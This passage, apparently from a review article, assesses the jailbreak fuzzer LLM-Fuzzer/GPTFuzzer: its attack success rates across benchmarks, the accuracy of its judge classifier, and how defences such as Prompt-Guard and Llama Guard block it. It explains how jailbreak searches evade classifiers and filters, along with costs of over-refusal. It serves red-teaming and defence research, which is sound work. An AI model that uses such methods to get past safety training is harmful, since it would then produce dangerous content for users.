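Yu and colleagues claim a similar role for the tool. They say it can complement human red teams and make their work more scalable, but they don't propose replacing them. This division of labour is reasonable because the program can check with little effort whether variations on known attacks still work after each update, which leaves people more time to look for attacks that aren't in its seed pool.

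## How have later benchmarks and defences used the work?

Other researchers have run LLM-Fuzzer as an attack, used it as a baseline for new attacks, adopted its oracle as a ready-made classifier, and tested defences against its templates. The attack success rates they report for it are mostly lower than those in the original paper, though much of the difference comes from how they ran the tests.

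These tests used GPTFuzzer, the preprint's version of the program. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) and *EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) came out months before the USENIX paper, and the later *JailbreakRadar* and *TurboFuzzLLM* still cite the preprint. Since the method hardly changed between versions, their results are also evidence about LLM-Fuzzer. The USENIX paper is cited in work that applies fuzzing to other problems, such as *ORFuzz* (2025), which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether they keep to an assigned role.

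The names are easy to confuse. FuzzLLM is a different system from LLM-Fuzzer, which Dongyu Yao and three co-authors presented at a signal processing conference in 2024. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026), a paper on making jailbreak fuzzing more efficient, lists FuzzLLM, GPTFuzzer and LLM-Fuzzer separately. TurboFuzzLLM, despite its name, builds on GPTFuzzer. Some benchmarks also shorten GPTFuzzer to GPTFuzz.

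### Results as an attack

Zhou and colleagues built a toolkit that lets people run 11 jailbreak methods, including GPTFuzzer, with a few lines of code. In March 2024 they reported results for all 11 on ten models. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 65% of questions on average, the seventh-highest rate. It scored between 82% and 99% on six open models with weaker safeguards, but only 41% on Llama-2-13B, 35% on GPT-3.5, 31% on Llama-2-7B and 0% on GPT-4.

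In the USENIX paper, the fuzzer found jailbreaks for about 97% of the questions on GPT-3.5 and 90% on Llama-2-7B. The choice of questions doesn't obviously explain the gap between these results and those of Zhou and colleagues, who used AdvBench. That popular set of harmful requests is quite repetitive, with only 58 distinct behaviours by Mazeika and colleagues' count, so one topic that is hard to jailbreak can strongly affect the score. But the USENIX questions were all ones on which the 77 seeds had failed, while AdvBench wasn't filtered this way, so if anything AdvBench should have been easier for the fuzzer.

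The judge is a more likely cause. LLM-Fuzzer takes its final score from the oracle, a classifier. In the toolkit, the oracle only guides the search, and GPT-4 Turbo then decides whether the result is a jailbreak, so a response that the classifier wrongly accepted counts as a failure.

This could matter a great deal on a resistant model. Suppose one attempt in 50 truly succeeds, and the classifier makes random errors at the rates Zhou and colleagues measured, catching 84.49% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagging 3.92% of other responses. With 500 attempts per question, nearly every run would end in an apparent success, so the authors' scoring would give almost 100%. Only about 31% of those successes would be real, and the toolkit's scoring would give that figure instead. This is only an illustration, because the true success rate per attempt is unknown. It is consistent with the high scores on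 weak models, where real successes would far outnumber false alarms.

Implementation details can also change an attack's measured success rate. The toolkit's component list for GPTFuzzer includes two operators that the original lacks, one for changing the style and one for translation, and leaves out Generate. If the list is accurate, Zhou and colleagues tested a variant. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details can matter by having AI agents reproduce five other attacks from the papers that describe them. The average success rate was 86.3% when the agents could consult the original code and 66.5% when they couldn't. Mazeika and colleagues report that the permitted length of the model's reply can change a success rate by up to 30% when the judge works by matching phrases.

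*JailbreakRadar* ranks GPTFuzzer eighth of 17 attacks, with an average success rate of 58% on nine models. Five of the attacks ran only on the open models, so their averages aren't comparable. Among the 12 that ran on all nine models, GPTFuzzer came sixth. *JailbreakRadar* limited it to 50 template modifications per question, whereas the original paper allowed up to 500 queries.

One of the attacks that ranked above GPTFuzzer was a single hand-written template from JailbreakChat, which averaged 62% without any search. GPTFuzzer did better than this template only on Meta's three Llama models, by 41% to 13% on Llama 2, 31% to 0% on Llama 3, and 25% to 0% on Llama 3.1. This supports using the fuzzer on models whose developers have already dealt with the well-known templates. On a less well-defended model, a tester should probably try those templates first.

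Llama 3 and 3.1 both answered 39% of the questions when asked directly, but fewer when GPTFuzzer placed the questions inside jailbreak templates. For Llama 3.1, this average hides the attack's success in the most serious categories. The model refused every direct request in five categories, including physical harm and malicious software, while GPTFuzzer succeeded on between 7% and 37%. The question set also includes mild categories, such as political activities and adult content, where the model answered at least 90% of direct requests. It often refused the same requests inside a template, presumably because it recognised the template as suspicious.

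Several benchmarks leave the attack out. Mazeika and colleagues list it among earlier methods but leave it out of their 18 methods without explaining why. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, started their public collection of jailbreak prompts with JailbreakChat, the automated attacks PAIR and GCG, and a set of attacks based on random search. They mention GPTFuzzer only as related work.

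Fang and colleagues also leave LLM-Fuzzer out of their 30 attacks, probably because they accepted only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and Yu and colleagues had used their own 100 questions. Because of these omissions, there are few standardised results for the attack on recent models, but none of the omissions is evidence that it is weak.

### The classifier on other people's data

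The oracle is useful on its own, since anyone can download it and label thousands of responses in minutes. Two groups have compared it with human labels that its authors didn't produce:

| Labelled responses | GPTFuzzer's classifier | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: 1,540 | 96.16% | 92.01% |
| Zhou and colleagues: 400 | 90.50% | 93.50% |
| Mazeika and colleagues: about 600 | 75.42% | 88.37% |

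The GPT-4 column combines different judges, because the model version and instructions vary from row to row. Even so, its figures stay within about five points, while the classifier's fall by more than 20. The paper's validation figure clearly overstates how well the classifier does elsewhere.

The classifier still did fairly well in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues. GPT-4 Turbo beat it by 12 responses out of 400, but took 12 minutes while the classifier took 15 seconds. The classifier also had the lowest false-alarm rate of the five methods compared, and false alarms are the most important error to avoid in fuzzing. However, it caught only about 84% of jailbreaks, against 94% for GPT-4 Turbo.

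Mazeika and colleagues set a different task, in which a response counts only if it carries out the specific request, so harmful text on another subject does not count. They also tested the classifier on three kinds of unusual response. It was 96.3% accurate on random harmless paragraphs, 68.9% on responses that began with a refusal and then complied, and 35.2% on harmful responses to a different request.

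That last failure probably occurs because the classifier reads the response without the question, so it can't tell whether the response answers it. A fuzzer can therefore reward a template for making the model produce harmful text unrelated to the tester's question. A judge that reads both the question and the response would fix this, but would run somewhat more slowly.

Some of the fall to 75% would happen to any classifier tested against another group's labels. Mazeika and colleagues trained a classifier that agreed with their human labels 93.19% of the time. Chao and colleagues tested it on 300 responses, two thirds of them labelled by three of their own experts and the rest benign examples. Agreement was 78.3%, and the classifier wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the harmless responses. Chao and colleagues didn't test GPTFuzzer's classifier.

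HarmBench also partly addresses the problem of scoring an attack with the same judge that guided its search. Mazeika and colleagues supply two classifiers, one for the search and one for the final score, and forbid attackers from optimising against the second. The two classifiers made 51 and 41 errors on the labelled set, with 26 in common, so a template that exploits the first one's mistakes will often fail with the second. LLM-Fuzzer could adopt this arrangement without changing its search.

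### A baseline on a small budget

GPTFuzzer is a convenient baseline for new attack papers because its code is public. *TurboFuzzLLM*, a paper from Amazon Web Services, tested it on 200 behaviours from HarmBench. GPTFuzzer scored 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 58% on GPT-4 Turbo, 34% on GPT-4o mini and 28% on GPT-4o.

The team modified GPTFuzzer to make the comparison fair, giving it the same newer model for rewriting templates and the same HarmBench classifier that their own tool used. They also made engineering improvements, such as dropping a question from the search once a template had worked on it.

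The team allowed only 4,000 queries in total, though, or 20 per question. Trying one template on 200 questions takes 200 queries, so the search on GPT-4o could test only 20 to 28 new templates, even allowing for questions it dropped along the way. That isn't enough to rewrite each of the 77 seeds once, let alone learn which are worth developing. In the LLM-Fuzzer paper's main test of reusable templates, the fuzzer had 500 attempts.

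With five times the budget, GPTFuzzer's score on GPT-4o rose from 28% to 69%, while the average number of queries per jailbroken question nearly doubled, from 73 to 144. The 28% is therefore a fair measure of what the fuzzer can do with few queries, but a poor measure of how well GPT-4o would resist a patient tester. The team mainly criticises GPTFuzzer for trying every new template on every question, which often wastes queries.

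Old seeds may also weaken GPTFuzzer's results. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) compares two runs of GPTFuzzer on Llama-2-7B, one starting from the original 77 templates and the other from 48 templates produced by its earlier successes. The newer seeds gave better results with fewer queries. Part of this gain is a head start, because the fuzzer had already used queries to find the 48. But the result suggests that a tester who runs the program regularly should save the successful templates and start from them next time. The seeds that come with the code date from 2023, and a baseline that uses them will look weaker each year.

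### Testing and training defences

Yu and colleagues published their findings partly so that developers could test and improve their models. *JailbreakRadar* has the most direct test of defences against the preprint's attack. Its researchers put eight defences around the nine models and measured how often each attack still succeeded. For GPTFuzzer, the averages were:

| Defence | Success rate |
|---|---|
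| None | 58% |
| Perplexity filter, which blocks unnatural text | 58% |
| Reminder to the model to behave responsibly | 50% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 50% |
| Llama Guard | 40% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30% |
| Erase, which checks the prompt with parts removed | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 18% |
| Prompt-Guard | 1% |
| All eight together | 0% |

The perplexity filter has no effect on LLM-Fuzzer because its templates are ordinary prose. Prompt-Guard, a small Meta model that screens prompts for jailbreaks, stops nearly all of them. It works equally well against the study's other attacks that start from hand-written templates, but it barely affects some attacks that write their prompts from scratch. Two of those still succeeded on 16% and 19% of questions with all eight defences in place.

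The researchers conclude that attacks built on a fixed set of seeds produce similar prompts, which are therefore easy to detect. Yu and colleagues had acknowledged this similarity in the preprint, and the defence results suggest that it is the method's most serious limitation. A developer who runs LLM-Fuzzer on a model without defences may find many jailbreaks that a simple filter would block, but miss the kind that would get past it.

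The 1% figure may still overstate Prompt-Guard's effectiveness. Chao and colleagues argue that a proper test of a defence needs an adaptive attack, one developed against the defended system. Prompts developed on an undefended model show only the minimum that an attacker could achieve. A fuzzer is well suited to adaptive testing because it can count a blocked prompt as a failure and continue searching. It would be worth testing whether rewrites of the same 77 seeds could get past a filter that recognises their style.

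A defence can also seem more effective than it is if the model's own safety training already blocks some attacks. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend measuring what a defence adds to that training. On Llama 3.1, for example, GPTFuzzer succeeded on only 25% of questions without a filter, so even a perfect filter could lower the success rate by only 25 percentage points. They also found that defences can make models slower, less useful and more likely to refuse harmless requests.

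The other proposed use is as training data. The closest example is from the *TurboFuzzLLM* team, who used prompts from their own tool rather than from GPTFuzzer. They collected 1,171 prompts that had jailbroken Gemma 7B, a small Google model, paired each with a safe response, and trained the model on the pairs. Before the training, a new search with 4,000 queries jailbroke the model on all 200 HarmBench questions. Afterwards it succeeded on 26% of them, and each success took about 76 queries instead of 7. The success rate of the team's old templates on 100 JailbreakBench questions fell from 100% to 35%.

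These are large improvements, but both tests were easy because the training prompts included the same questions. Of the 1,171 training prompts, 971 came from the JailbreakBench test that the team then repeated. The first test is more convincing because the search could write new templates, but it doesn't show how the model handles new questions. A model that refused everything would score perfectly, and the team doesn't report how often the retrained model refuses harmless requests.

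Such training is also unlikely to protect against other kinds of attack. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against GCG, it became much more resistant to GCG but improved less against attacks that work differently. They suggest training on several diverse attacks. LLM-Fuzzer's templates could be part of that mix, but training on them alone would be a poor substitute.

### Jailbreak robustness in 2026

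Newer models resist more attacks, but unevenly. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 attacks on ten models with the same questions and judge. On average, the attacks succeeded 78.8% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 29.5% against GPT-5.1, which newer OpenAI models have since superseded. Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, but another worked on 94% of questions. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average, about 9%, yet one attack worked on 82% of questions. An average can therefore hide a serious weakness, and so can a test that relies on one method. Mia and colleagues similarly concluded from tests on two small open models that good behaviour on plain harmful requests doesn't imply resistance to jailbreaks. They also tested the models as agents, which plan, use tools and keep a memory, and found that these steps can be unsafe even when a filter has made the final response safe. LLM-Fuzzer's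 oracle checks only the response, so it would miss such failures.
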